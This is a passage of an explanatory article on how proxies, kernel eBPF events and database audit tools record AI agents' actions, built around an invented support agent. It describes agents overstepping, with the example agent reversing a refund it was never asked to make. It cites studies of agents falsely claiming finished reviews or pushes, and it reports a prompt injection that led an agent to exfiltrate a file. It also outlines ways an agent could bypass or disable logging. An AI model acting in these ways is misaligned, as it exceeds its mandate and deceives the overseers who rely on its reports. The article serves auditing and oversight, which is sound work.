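# Recording AI agents' actions through proxies and making the logs readable to human reviewers

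## What does a proxy record when an AI agent works on real systems?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on other systems to complete a task. Most of these actions are ordinary, such as querying a database, reading a file or sending a request to a payment service. Organisations that let agents act on live systems want to be able to find out afterwards what the agents did. One way is to send the agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that receives the traffic, can inspect and record it, and passes it on to the target system (the database, server or service on which the agent acts). In many products, this server is called a gateway.

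A proxy records the requests that pass through it, usually with the time, the account used for the connection and the outcome, and sometimes with the data returned. It normally doesn't record the agent's reasons, and it records nothing about actions that bypass it.

### From a request to a finished task

Coding agents are the best-documented kind, and they work in a cycle. As Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes it, the user's prompt (the written request) goes to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, groups the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and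 adds that these phases blend together. The model produces text and other software acts on it, so the model never touches a database directly. Every action therefore exists as a structured message before it has any effect, which makes recording feasible.

The cycle can repeat many times. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found a median of 59 actions per session across 5,851 sessions by real developers.

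Later sections will return to this invented example. Dana, who works in customer support at an online shop, asks the shop's AI support agent why the shop refunded order 4471 twice. The agent queries the refunds table in SQL, the standard language for databases, and finds both refunds. It reads the log file of the refund worker, the background program that issues refunds. Then it calls the payments API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and reverses one of the refunds. Dana receives a short written explanation. But she had only asked a question, and nobody had told the agent to move money. A reviewer, the person who later reads the record, will want to determine whether the agent should have reversed the refund.

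### Sessions, events and audit logs

A session is one bounded period in which one identity has access to one target system. Dana's single question can therefore produce three sessions, one each with the database, the machine that holds the log file, and the payments service.

An event is one structured log entry, such as a query or an API request. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for chief information security officers, lists what an entry should contain, including the user or agent that started the action, the time, the input, the resources involved, any tool calls, and whether the action succeeded. An audit log is the set of events an organisation keeps so that someone can later establish who did what and when. Some laws and security standards require one.

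A session recording is an ordered record of what passed during a session, complete enough to replay or reconstruct it. An audit log is less detailed and may have only one line for the start of a session and one for the end. Teleport, a company whose software controls access to servers and databases, stores audit logs and session recordings separately and builds each recording as an ordered sequence of structured events.

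A proxy in the middle of an encrypted connection can copy only scrambled bytes unless it decrypts the traffic. Teleport's documentation describes how its proxy does this for SSH, the protocol for working on a remote machine's command line. The proxy presents a certificate that the client trusts, decrypts the connection, and opens a second connection to the destination. It can then read both sides, and it acts as "a pipe" between them while checking permissions, recording the session and emitting audit events. To record database queries, the proxy must also be able to parse the message format that the client and server use.

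### Four places to make a record

The proxy is one of four places where an organisation can record Dana's agent at work, and the other three hold information that the proxy does not.

The agent's own software can log every tool call as it happens, along with Dana's prompt and any text the model produced between calls. This log gives the most information about why something happened. It also covers tools that run locally and send nothing over the network.

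The proxy can record the text of the SQL query and the request that reversed the refund, each with a time and an account. It records the agent reading the log file only if the agent reached the file over a connection that runs through the proxy. If the file is on the agent's own machine, the proxy's record shows the query followed directly by the reversal and omits the evidence the agent presumably acted on.

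The operating system of the agent's machine can record program launches, file openings and network connections, whichever program causes them. On Linux, tools often do this with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. These records show which process opened the log file and when. They also show the connection to the payments service, but normally not the readable content of an encrypted request.

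The target systems also keep their own records, whether or not the client went through a proxy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give the example of Alibaba Cloud's ActionTrail service, which records when credentials are created, modified or retrieved. For order 4471, the payments service's ledger is the best evidence that the reversal took effect, because a proxy can show only that a request went out and a reply came back. But the ledger may well name only the shop's account, without showing that Dana or even an agent was involved.

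No single recording point covers all of this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an agent's tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, which makes their actions hard to account for.

### Why a record from outside the agent is better evidence

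Dana reads the agent's final message and none of these records. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how accurately such messages describe the agent's work.

An agent's final message leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final messages with the logs of the same sessions and found that a message referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a message that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log. Their second finding is a bigger problem for reviewers. When an agent had kept to its stated plan, its message tended to match its actions, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more the message matched the plan instead. In one case they checked by hand, the agent reported that it had pushed changes to a remote repository, but the log contained no push command.

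In a controlled study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' claims about their work with their tool calls. Twelve models reviewed sets of files in tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. A file counted as read if the tool calls showed that even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in an explicit false claim of a complete review, and a further 27.5% did not disclose the gap. A language model sorted the messages into these categories, which may have introduced some error, but the count of unread files does not depend on it. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

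*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, also found that the agent misrepresented its actions in 10.3% of cases. Because the study covers only complaints, this figure doesn't show how often agents do so in general. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe what the agent observed even when the task succeeds. Most of this evidence comes from coding and file review, so a support agent like Dana's might do better or worse.

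These results support preferring logs to messages, but they don't show that the logs should come from a proxy. Both Smyth and colleagues and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked the messages against logs from the agent's own software, which writes them automatically as each call happens, without the model composing them. The case for keeping a log outside the agent's process is separate and depends on who can change the record.

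hoop.dev's *Getting session recording right for AI agents* makes that case bluntly: an agent runs its own code, so its logging "can be disabled, altered, or simply omitted", and the recorder therefore belongs in the path between the agent and the target. The company sells exactly this kind of gateway, but the reasoning does not depend on its word. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical case in which a company lets an agent install software patches and grants it write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes them, because its permissions allow it to. Nothing has malfunctioned and the agent has no scheme of its own. The agencies advise operators to isolate agents where they have no write access to logs, and to use several independent monitoring systems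 that check agents' reports against system logs.

A proxy offers this independence only if the rest of the setup protects it. An agent with a database password and a direct network route can bypass the proxy, and one that can write to the store where the recordings are kept is in the same position as the patching agent. Attackers can also target the proxy. Teleport considers recording SSH sessions at the proxy less secure than recording them on the server, partly because an attacker with physical access to the proxy could read decrypted traffic and client keys in its memory.

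### From human administrators to agents

Organisations first bought or built recording tools to track what human system administrators did, because administrators' accounts can read or destroy almost anything. Software that controls such accounts is called privileged access management. Okta's *Session recording* describes a typical setup, in which a gateway records SSH and remote-desktop sessions for audit, training or server monitoring. SIMP's *Session Audit*, the manual of a toolkit for securing Linux machines, describes two programs that record on the machine itself. One logs the shell sessions of privileged users and can replay them, and the other captures the keystrokes of the root user, the Linux account with full control of the system. Both stop recording when the terminal hides what the user types, to avoid collecting passwords.

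These tools are designed for a person at a screen. Teleport says its SSH recordings are meant to document what a user saw, and its remote desktop recordings capture the screen contents and mouse input. Teleport also covers databases and web applications, where there may be no screen worth recording, so it records queries or request events instead. A nightly script or an AI agent leaves the same sort of entries in these recordings as an administrator typing a query by hand. Vendors such as hoop.dev can therefore now offer gateway recording for agents without inventing much.

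### What changes when the client is an agent

The most visible difference between an agent and a human administrator is speed. A colleague can watch an administrator type, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. Reviewers then work mostly from the record after the fact, when there is more of it to read. The directorate recommends that developers log tool use in a form people can read, though a readable list of queries still falls short of explaining what the agent was trying to do.

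Some agents also start sub-agents and give them parts of the task. In experiments by Smyth and colleagues, two of the models did so in 74 of 100 runs each, without being told to delegate. Bengio and colleagues describe set-ups that create, clone and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that lasting credentials become impractical. The events of one task can then be spread across many overlapping sessions and identities, some of which no longer exist by the time anyone looks.

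An investigator can ask an administrator a month later why she ran a command, but a language model retains nothing of a session beyond the text that the software feeds back to it, unless the agent keeps separate notes. According to OpenAI, this text has a maximum length, which a long run of tool calls can exhaust. If asked later, the agent will generate a new explanation from whatever part of the transcript it receives. Rerunning the task doesn't help much either, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

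A proxy in front of the target system may also fail to record the purpose of the work. An administrator's reasons are often recorded in a ticket or a change request, but an agent's purpose may exist only in the prompt, which goes to the model and not to the target system. In Dana's case, the proxy in front of the payments API receives a well-formed request to reverse a refund on order 4471, from an account with the right permissions. The request doesn't show that she had only asked for an explanation. To compare her question with the reversal, a reviewer needs the log from the agent's own software, or a proxy that also carries the traffic between the agent and its model.

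## How does a proxy record the SQL an agent runs?

A proxy records SQL much as it records an SSH session, by sitting between two connections, but for SQL it writes an event for each query. Teleport's *Database Access Architecture* describes the steps for Teleport's product in enough detail to follow the shop's agent from its login to its query on the refunds table.

### From login to database connection

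The agent first logs in to Teleport and receives a certificate, a signed digital document that ties a cryptographic key to an identity. It then chooses a database and receives a second, short-lived certificate for it. Teleport describes these steps for a person typing commands, but software can run the same commands. An ordinary database client, such as PostgreSQL's psql, presents the database certificate to Teleport's Proxy Service, which checks it and uses it to identify the requested database.

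The Proxy Service passes the connection to a second Teleport program, the Database Service, and the two together make up the proxy. The Database Service can sit behind the company's firewall because it opens an outbound tunnel to the Proxy Service and maintains it. A new certificate identifies the agent to the Database Service, which connects to the database only after checking that the agent is allowed to use it. The Database Service then forwards traffic in both directions, interprets the messages and sends events to the audit log.

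The database requires a login too, and the Database Service supplies it. The service logs in through the cloud provider's identity system if Amazon or Google hosts the database, and presents a certificate if the company runs the database itself. Teleport's *Database Access with Self-Hosted MySQL or MariaDB* explains that the company configures its database to trust a Teleport certificate authority (a service that signs certificates), so nobody has to store a long-lived password. Engineers call this credential injection because the proxy adds the credential on the way, and the agent never holds it. An agent that finds a direct network route to the database still can't log in, unless somebody has left an old account with a password the agent can find. A thief could copy the agent's own certificate and use it until it expires, but only to connect through the proxy, which would record the thief's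 queries as well.

This depends on which certificates the database trusts. Teleport split its database certificate authority in two as a security fix, according to Teleport's *Database Access with Self-Hosted CockroachDB*. One authority now signs the certificates that database servers present, and the other signs short-lived certificates for clients. Databases accept only the client certificates at login, so a server's certificate can't be used to log in.

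The account the proxy uses also limits what an agent can do. Teleport's guide to connecting AI programs to databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for offering tools to agents, shows how to create a read-only PostgreSQL user. *How to Eliminate Shared Database Passwords* (Johns, 2026), a post on Teleport's blog, describes a role for write access that requires a person to touch a hardware key before the session opens. A read-only account would have been enough for the query about order 4471, but it wouldn't have stopped the reversal, because the agent made that through the payments API.

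### Why the proxy must end the encrypted connection

PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* documents the database's wire protocol, the format of the messages between client and server. A client that wants encryption sends a short request, and the server answers S for yes or N for no. If the answer is S, the two sides agree on keys and encrypt everything that follows, starting with the startup message that names the user and the database.

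Only the two ends of the connection hold the keys, so a device that just forwarded the bytes couldn't log even the account name. As with SSH, the proxy therefore has to be an end itself, acting as the server to the agent and as the client to the database.

Login is another reason the proxy needs a second connection. A client that authenticates with a certificate signs data specific to that connection, so the proxy can't pass the agent's login on to the database and needs its own credential. Teleport's *Database Access FAQ* lists client certificates and the cloud providers' identity systems as the only login methods Teleport supports for PostgreSQL.

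An attacker could also try to read the traffic by sitting between the agent and the database, and certificate checks exist to prevent that. The agent's client accepts the proxy's certificate because the company has configured the client to trust it. The proxy should in turn check the database's certificate. Teleport lets operators turn that check off but recommends against it, because the check confirms that the proxy has connected to the intended database. Without it, the proxy could accurately record traffic with an impostor.

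Once decrypted, the messages are easy to separate. PostgreSQL's *Overview* explains that each one begins with a byte for its type and four bytes for its length, except the startup message, which has no type byte. A proxy can therefore pick out the messages that carry SQL. It also has to track the connection's state, because the COPY command, which moves data in bulk, switches the connection into a mode where the messages carry raw data. An older feature lets a client call a database function without SQL, so a proxy that looked only for query text would miss the call.

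### The event for one query

A Teleport event for the agent's query about Dana's order could look like this. The values are invented, and the real event has more fields.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.31Z",
  "event": "db.session.query",
  "user": "support-agent",
  "db_user": "refunds_reader",
  "db_protocol": "postgres",
  "db_service": "shop-orders",
  "db_name": "orders",
  "db_query": "SELECT amount, created_at FROM refunds WHERE order_id = 4471;",
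  "success": true,
  "sid": "5b0c7e52-1d0e-4c55-9a53-0f6a4f1f7c11",
  "ei": 2
}
```

Teleport's *Access Monitoring Event Reference* defines the fields. `user` is the agent's Teleport user name, and `db_user` is the account on the database. `db_service` names the Teleport service that proxied the connection, and `db_query` holds the query string. `sid` identifies the session, so a reviewer can collect all the queries from one connection. `ei` increases through the sequence of events, which helps when two queries have nearly the same time. Another field can hold the identifier of the hardware key that a person touched to start the session, which would show that somebody approved the session but not any particular query in it.

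The proxy records failed queries under a separate event type, `db.session.query.failed`. These events are worth keeping because a series of refused queries may be the first sign that an agent is attempting things outside its task.

The event has no field for the data a query returns. Teleport's replay of PostgreSQL sessions shows either an error or a success with the number of rows affected after each query. For other databases, the recording is available only as a list of events like the one above.

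### Two ways to send the same query

The event above is for a case where the agent's software sent a simple query, PostgreSQL's term for a single message with the complete SQL text, including the order number. PostgreSQL replies with a description of the columns, one message for each row, a message that the command is complete, and finally a message that it is ready for the next query.

The other form is the extended query, which splits the work into steps and sends the SQL text separately from the values. For Dana's order, the messages would contain the following.

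| Message | Content for the refunds query |
|---|---|
| Parse | `SELECT amount, created_at FROM refunds WHERE order_id = $1` |
| Bind | the value `4471` for the placeholder `$1` |
| Execute | the instruction to run the statement and return all rows |
| Sync | the end of the series |

Parse creates a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL has analysed but can't run yet because a value is missing. Bind fills in the value and Execute runs the result. A named prepared statement lasts until the session ends, so the agent's software can send the SQL text once and then bind a different order number to it hundreds of times.

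If a log keeps the SQL text but not the bound values, its entry for Dana's question ends in `order_id = $1` and would be identical if the agent had looked up a stranger's order. If the agent had looked up 500 orders, the log might contain 500 identical lines, or only one if the recorder writes an event only when it receives Parse. The loss is worse for writes. An entry such as `UPDATE refunds SET status = $1 WHERE refund_id = $2` doesn't show which refund the agent changed or what status it set.

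An agent's queries will probably use the extended form, since most PostgreSQL libraries use it by default, according to CipherStash's *Audit features*, the documentation of a commercial PostgreSQL proxy. Auditing tools have not always recorded the values used in prepared statements. Percona's *Audit plugin, log values used in prepared statements* is a user's request for the company, which maintains a version of the MySQL database, to add them to its audit log. In a 2017 reply, Michael Coburn pointed the user to other logs for the values and said the audit log was meant as a trail of activity. Six years later, Oleksandr Kachan reported that a newer plugin records the values for each execution.

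Teleport's event has a field for parameter values, `db_query_parameters`. To fill such a field, a proxy must keep track of which Parse message contained the SQL and which values Bind supplied, because Execute contains neither. Clients may also send values in a binary format that the proxy has to decode. The event format of a small open-source proxy documented on Docs.rs, a site for Rust libraries, includes a flag for values the proxy could not fully decode. A reviewer can then distinguish a query without values from one whose values the proxy failed to capture.

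SQL has its own commands for preparing a statement and running it later. These can cause the opposite problem, where a simple query contains the values but not the statement. For example, `EXECUTE find_refunds(4471)` includes the order number, but the statement it runs was sent earlier in the session. Some proxies also remove values on purpose to keep personal data out of the log.

### What the query text does not show

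A reviewer may also need to know what the database did with a query, which the SQL text doesn't show even with every value filled in. The refunds query, for example, doesn't show whether the agent found two refunds, one or none. Running it again a month later can't establish this, because the table may have changed. CipherStash likewise says that a record of the executed SQL isn't enough to establish which rows a client received, and that working out the extent of a data breach can be slow manual work.

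The statement a proxy records can also make the server run a lot of other SQL that never crosses the network. A query may name a view, which is a stored query over other tables, or call a stored procedure, which is a program kept in the database. An insert may activate a trigger, which is code the database runs automatically. In each case, the proxy receives only the outer statement and its result.

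pgAudit, an extension that adds audit logging to PostgreSQL, illustrates the problem in its documentation with a deliberately obscure example. A block of code joins the strings `import` and `ant_table` and creates a table under the combined name. An auditor who searches PostgreSQL's ordinary log for `important_table` finds nothing, because the log holds only the block as the client sent it. A proxy's log would have the same defect. pgAudit writes a second entry with the statement that actually ran and the full name of the table.

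A query in the record may also have had no lasting effect. PostgreSQL groups statements into transactions, whose changes either all take effect (a commit) or all disappear (a rollback). Suppose an agent sends one simple query with three statements that insert a refund, divide one by zero, and insert another refund. The division fails, so PostgreSQL undoes the first insert and never attempts the second. If the agent had explicitly opened a transaction and put a COMMIT right after the first insert, that insert would survive. A misspelled keyword anywhere in the query would prevent every statement from running, because PostgreSQL checks the syntax of the whole query before running any of it.

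A success message for a single statement doesn't show that its change was committed. Inside an open transaction, an update can complete normally and a later ROLLBACK can still undo it. A lost connection can also undo it, because PostgreSQL rolls back any transaction that is still open when a connection ends.

The proxy receives most of what it needs to work out which statements took effect. Whenever PostgreSQL is ready for the next query, it sends a message that includes the transaction status, so the proxy can track whether a transaction is still open. But the proxy has to match replies to requests carefully, because a client may send a series of extended queries without waiting for replies, and after an error PostgreSQL discards the rest of the series up to the next Sync. A recorder that writes an event as soon as each query arrives will then have logged statements that the database never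 ran. Conversely, if the client disconnects during a write, PostgreSQL will probably finish the work before it detects the disconnection and may commit it, though no confirmation reaches the client or the log.

CipherStash's proxy records one event when it receives a statement and another when the database returns the result. *Data access events* describes an identifier that links the two, along with fields for the duration, any error, and the number of rows returned or altered. If a received statement has no matching completion event, the reviewer at least knows that the outcome is uncertain.

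### Recording the rows that came back

Since the replies pass through the proxy, it could copy every row. But the recording would then duplicate the customer data the company is trying to protect, and a broad query could produce a recording as large as the table. A row count takes much less space and is often useful. A count of two would show that the agent had found both of Dana's refunds, and a count of 200,000 would be a reason to look further.

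CipherStash records the identifiers of the rows, which give more detail than a count but less than a full copy. In most tables, a column called the primary key identifies each row uniquely. The agent's query selects only the amount and date of each refund, so the result would not include the key. CipherStash's proxy detects this from the database's structure and adds the key column to the query before sending it on. When the result arrives, the proxy records the identifiers, removes the added column, and returns the columns the agent requested. The event might then list refunds 88120 and 88131.

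After a breach, an investigator could use such a record to list the affected customers without having kept a copy of their data. CipherStash says the effect on performance is negligible because databases always index primary keys and the query already refers to the table.

This method doesn't capture everything a query reads. The key identifies a row but doesn't preserve its contents, so if somebody corrects refund 88131 the next day, the amount the agent read may be gone. A query for a total, such as `SELECT sum(amount) FROM refunds`, combines many rows into one figure, and the proxy can't add a key to it without changing the result. Rows that a stored procedure reads for its own calculations may never appear in the result. The proxy also adds a column to the query it records, so an investigator who compares the agent's SQL with the database's log should expect an extra column in the log.

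### The database's own record

pgAudit runs inside PostgreSQL and writes to the server's ordinary log. Installing it is not enough to get a record, because the setting that selects which kinds of statement to log, such as reads, writes or function calls, starts out as "none". With reads and writes selected, its record of the refunds query would differ from Teleport's as follows.

| | Teleport's query event | pgAudit's log entry |
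|---|---|---|
| Connections covered | those that pass through Teleport | those that reach the database by any route |
| Tables involved | only as they appear in the SQL | optionally, a named entry for each table |
| SQL inside functions | only the outer call | the inner statements too, if the settings select them |
| Bound values | in a separate field | only after an administrator turns them on |
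| Rows | a count, in the PostgreSQL replay | a count, after an administrator turns it on |
| Identity | Teleport user and database account | database account, if the log prefix includes it |
| Who can switch it off | the proxy's administrators | a database superuser |

pgAudit's greater detail has a price. Its documentation warns that it can generate an enormous volume of logging, with a log many times the size of the inserted data, and that it can noticeably slow the database. To reduce the load, an administrator can restrict it to chosen tables, but then has to add each new table by hand. This narrower mode also omits TRUNCATE, the command that empties a table, which is one of the commands an investigator would most want to find.

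According to its documentation, pgAudit can't reliably audit a superuser, which is an account with unrestricted rights over the database. The documentation suggests restricting access to such accounts. If the shop had let its agent connect as a superuser, the agent could have turned pgAudit off with one SET command. The proxy would have recorded that command like any other SQL. On a managed service, more people can turn pgAudit off. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* describes a configuration flag that an administrator changes outside the database, from the cloud console or the command line.

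The proxy's administrators can stop or reconfigure it too. pgAudit still records queries that bypass the proxy, if its settings cover them. Comparing the two records is most useful when different people control them, so that nobody can quietly disable both.

The records also differ in whom they identify. pgAudit's own columns contain no user name, but an administrator can add the database account, along with the time and server process number, to the prefix that PostgreSQL puts on each log line. If the support agent, a reporting script and three engineers all connect through the proxy as `refunds_reader`, pgAudit's entries don't distinguish between them. Teleport's event includes both the Teleport user and the database account. This identifies the person, workload or AI agent responsible for a query only if each has its own Teleport identity, although Johns claims it always does. Even then,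 the event wouldn't name Dana, who asked the question.

A reviewer who wants both the identity from the proxy and the detail from pgAudit has to match the two logs, which share no event number. When a connection starts, PostgreSQL sends the client, which here is the proxy, the ID of the process that will handle it. pgAudit's log lines can include the same ID. If the proxy stores the ID with the session, a reviewer can start from a function call that the proxy attributes to the support agent and search pgAudit's log for the statements the function ran. Servers reuse process IDs, so the reviewer has to match the times as well.

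## How are file reads and shell commands recorded?

The support agent found both refunds in the database and then read the refund worker's log file. Its database query travelled over a network connection, where a proxy could record it, but a file read often produces no network traffic for a proxy to record. When a program reads a file on its own machine, it calls the kernel, the core of the operating system, which copies the contents into the program's memory.

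Whether the log file appears in a proxy's records therefore depends on how the agent reached it. The table applies the event types in Teleport's *Audit Events and Records* to four ways the agent could have reached the file.

| How the agent reads the log file | What Teleport records without kernel events |
|---|---|
| Copies the file from the server through Teleport | the file's path, its length and the action "read" |
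| Runs a single command on the server through Teleport | the text of the command and its exit code |
| Opens a shell through Teleport and runs a script there | what the terminal displays |
| Runs on the server itself and opens the file directly | nothing |

Copying the log file through Teleport produces the clearest entry, but the agent can then search its copy without producing another event. The entry for a single command includes the log file's name only if the command does. If the agent had run a diagnostic program that opens the log itself, the entry would include the program's name but not the file's.

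### What a terminal recording keeps

When the agent opens a shell through Teleport, Teleport also records the terminal. It saves the stream of bytes from the pseudo-terminal, the software that stands in for a screen and keyboard, so a reviewer can play it back later. In the Teleport blog post *BPF to transform SSH Sessions to Structured Event*, Jones (2020) compares this to playing a video and says the recordings are easy to understand. According to Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF*, they usually contain no passwords because they hold what the terminal displayed, not what the user typed.

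HashiCorp's *Session recording* describes how Boundary, the company's access product, uses a proxy called a worker to save all the data that passes between the user and the server. Boundary can replay an interactive shell, and it shows a single remote command next to its output. It stores file transfers but does not replay them, so a reviewer has to work from the stored data. A recording of one minute of simple shell activity takes about 20 KB, while a recording of a session that sends 50 MB of data takes about 50.1 MB.

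The main weakness of terminal recordings is that the text on screen can differ from what the machine ran. A script may run hundreds of commands and display one line. Programs can hide typed text, as they do when they ask for a password. Even when a command is visible, its text doesn't always reveal what it will do. HashiCorp warns that Boundary's playback also leaves out some session settings that can change what the server executes.

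Recordings can be hard to follow even when there is no bad intent. Jones mentions Ansible, a common tool for configuring servers, whose legitimate work is hard to follow from its output. An agent that writes a script for each task and then runs it leaves the same kind of recording.

Terminal recordings are also a poor basis for automatic alerts. Jones reports that Teleport's engineers considered searching the stream for patterns or parsing it, but concluded that both would raise too many false alarms. They decided to take events from the kernel instead.

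### From a kernel event to a session and a user

Teleport's Enhanced Session Recording runs on the server that the agent connects to, not in the proxy. That server needs Teleport's SSH software and Linux kernel 5.8 or later. The recording relies on eBPF programs in the kernel. Jones describes three, which report program launches, file openings and outgoing connections. They cover the whole machine, so Teleport has to work out which events belong to which session, which it does in five steps.

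1. The agent opens a session through Teleport. The Teleport software on the server starts a second copy of itself and places the copy in a control group (cgroup), a set of processes that Linux handles together under one ID.
2. Teleport notes whose session this is. A modified copy of its code on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents software written in the Go language, lists what it keeps: the session ID, the server ID, the Linux account, the Teleport user, and the number of the process through which Teleport finds the control group.
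3. Any program the agent starts joins the same control group, and so does any program that this program starts.
4. When one of these programs launches another, opens a file or makes a connection, an eBPF program runs in the kernel and sends out an event with the control group's ID.
5. Teleport matches the ID to the session and writes the event to the audit log, with the session and the user attached.

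Jones was writing in 2020. Later versions of Teleport may do the matching differently, though the sample events in its current guide still contain a control-group ID.

Kernel events capture much of what a terminal recording misses when a script runs, because every program the script launches produces an event even if nothing appears on the screen. One command can produce many events. In Jones's example, typing `man ls` to read a manual page launches eight more programs that format and display the text.

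The engineers chose eBPF partly because it uses little processing power. They ruled out Linux's older audit system because of its performance. Under heavy load, fanotify, another facility for watching files, used 67% of the processor, while the eBPF program that reports file openings used 1%. Jones takes these figures from a book by the performance engineer Brendan Gregg. eBPF avoids slowing the machine down partly by dropping events when the receiving software can't keep up.

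### The event for the refund worker's log

Suppose the agent logged in to the refund worker's server through Teleport and ran a short Python script to find order 4471 in the log. The audit log could then contain this entry. Its fields are modelled on Teleport's published events for commands and connections, and the values are invented.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:19.52Z",
  "event": "session.disk",
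  "user": "support-agent",
  "login": "support",
  "server_hostname": "refund-worker-1",
  "program": "python3",
  "path": "/var/log/refund-worker.log",
  "pid": 5190,
  "cgroup_id": 4127,
  "sid": "c1f7a9e0-64d2-4b1b-8a37-2d90e5b7f613",
  "ei": 9
}
```

Here `path` is the file, `program` is the software that opened it, and `login` is the Linux account. The meaning of `path` depends on the event type, so a reviewer needs to check the type first. Panther, a security-monitoring company, describes `path` as the location of a program in some Teleport events and of a copied file in others. The session ID differs from the one in the refunds query because the agent opened a separate session on this server. The reviewer has to connect the two events by the user name and the times, which are twelve seconds apart.

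The event shows that the script opened the file, but not which lines it read or what they contained. If the refund worker has since overwritten its log, the reviewer can no longer check whether the log contained any reason for the agent to reverse a refund.

Teleport wouldn't record this event with its default settings. Enhanced recording is off until an administrator enables it on each server. Even then, Teleport records only commands and network connections unless one of the user's roles also lists `disk`, its name for file events. Teleport probably leaves out file events by default because there are so many of them, since their default buffer is sixteen times as large as the buffer for commands or for connections.

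Without file events, the reviewer would find an entry for `python3` with the script's name among its arguments, but no mention of the log. If the agent had used `grep`, a standard search command, the arguments would have included the log's path, and the command event would have been nearly as useful as the file event. Operators therefore have more reason to turn on file events when an agent writes its own scripts.

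### How far to trust the server's own report

Kernel events come from the server whose activity they describe, so they are no longer reliable if an attacker has taken over that server. Jones points out that a terminal recording doesn't depend on the server to record its own activity, because the bytes of the session have to flow through Teleport.

The terminal recording has its full advantage only when the proxy makes it. By default, Teleport's software on the server makes the recording, and somebody who controls the server could interfere with that software too. An operator might therefore want the proxy to record the terminal and the server to report kernel events. Teleport's changelog for June 2026 lists a fix for a bug that had stopped servers from emitting those events in this arrangement. In *Faster threat detection with Boundary session recording + Auditbeat*, HashiCorp also suggests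 combining terminal recordings with kernel-level events from Auditbeat, a logging tool made by Elastic.

Teleport's guide warns that users with full administrative rights can interfere with the recording, and Jones says the recording works best for users without those rights. An agent whose work needs recording should therefore have an ordinary account. The guide also says the feature doesn't secure a server on its own. Operators still need access controls on core system files, restrictions on outgoing traffic and, where appropriate, a Linux security module such as SELinux, which limits what programs may do.

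Linking records to a session also creates gaps, because work done by a background service, such as a scheduled job, may fall outside the recorded session. If the shop ran its support agent as a service on the refund worker's server, the agent would never open a Teleport session there, so Teleport would have no session to attach the agent's file reads to.

Events that Teleport records may still lack some details. The guide lists the full path of a program behind a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), changes to the libraries a program loads, and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). An investigator may therefore learn that something called `python3` ran but not be certain which program it was or how its settings affected it.

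### Connecting the model's text to system events

Teleport's event shows who opened the log file but not why. Researchers call this disconnect between low-level events and the purpose of the work the "semantic gap". To narrow it, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's exchanges with its model alongside the system events on the same machine.

These exchanges are encrypted, so a proxy would have to act as an endpoint of the encrypted connection to read them. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions in libraries such as OpenSSL that an agent's software calls to send and receive encrypted data. It copies outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption, without changing the agent's code. An agent that uses a different encryption library may need different attachment points. Other eBPF programs report program launches, file openings and connections.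 A filter in the kernel passes on only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

AgentSight uses three clues to link a reply from the model to the events that follow. It checks whether the process behind an event descends from the agent, whether the event came within a short window after the reply (100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the event. If the model's reply contained the path of the refund worker's log and a process started by the agent opened that file 200 milliseconds later, all three clues would link the event to the reply. AgentSight then gives the linked trace to a second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, and reports that model's written analysis and confidence score.

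Zheng and colleagues present three case studies. In one, a coding agent had to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model judged that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. In another, the second model found that a research agent was repeating a failed web search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, AgentSight showed that six coding agents working together were delaying each other by locking files.

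The paper doesn't report how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm, so the cases show what it can detect but not how reliably. Zheng and colleagues say the three clues definitively establish cause and effect, which is too strong. A process can open a file just after a reply for an unrelated reason, and an action the agent delays by a minute falls outside the time window.

The researchers measured how much AgentSight slows Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. With AgentSight running, the agent took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project. The paper's claim of less than 3% overhead is based on the average of these figures, although two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. Each figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.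 Since the same agent can take different amounts of time on the same task, the small differences may be partly chance.

AgentSight would help the reviewer of order 4471 mainly by recording Dana's question. The model receives her request for an explanation as part of the prompt, so it would appear in the same trace as the agent's later connection to the payments service. The trace would also contain the model's replies, though these may not give the real reason for an action. AgentSight records activity only on the machine it runs on. If the agent read the log on another server over SSH, AgentSight would record the connection, but only a recorder on that server could record the file being opened.

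### Following files from one process to another

Descent from the agent stops being a useful clue once the agent leaves something behind in a file. Suppose the support agent saves a note about order 4471, and a reporting job reads the note that night. The job doesn't descend from the agent and may run hours after the agent has finished. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe an eBPF system that can make this connection. It puts a marker on the agent's process and spreads the marker by four rules:

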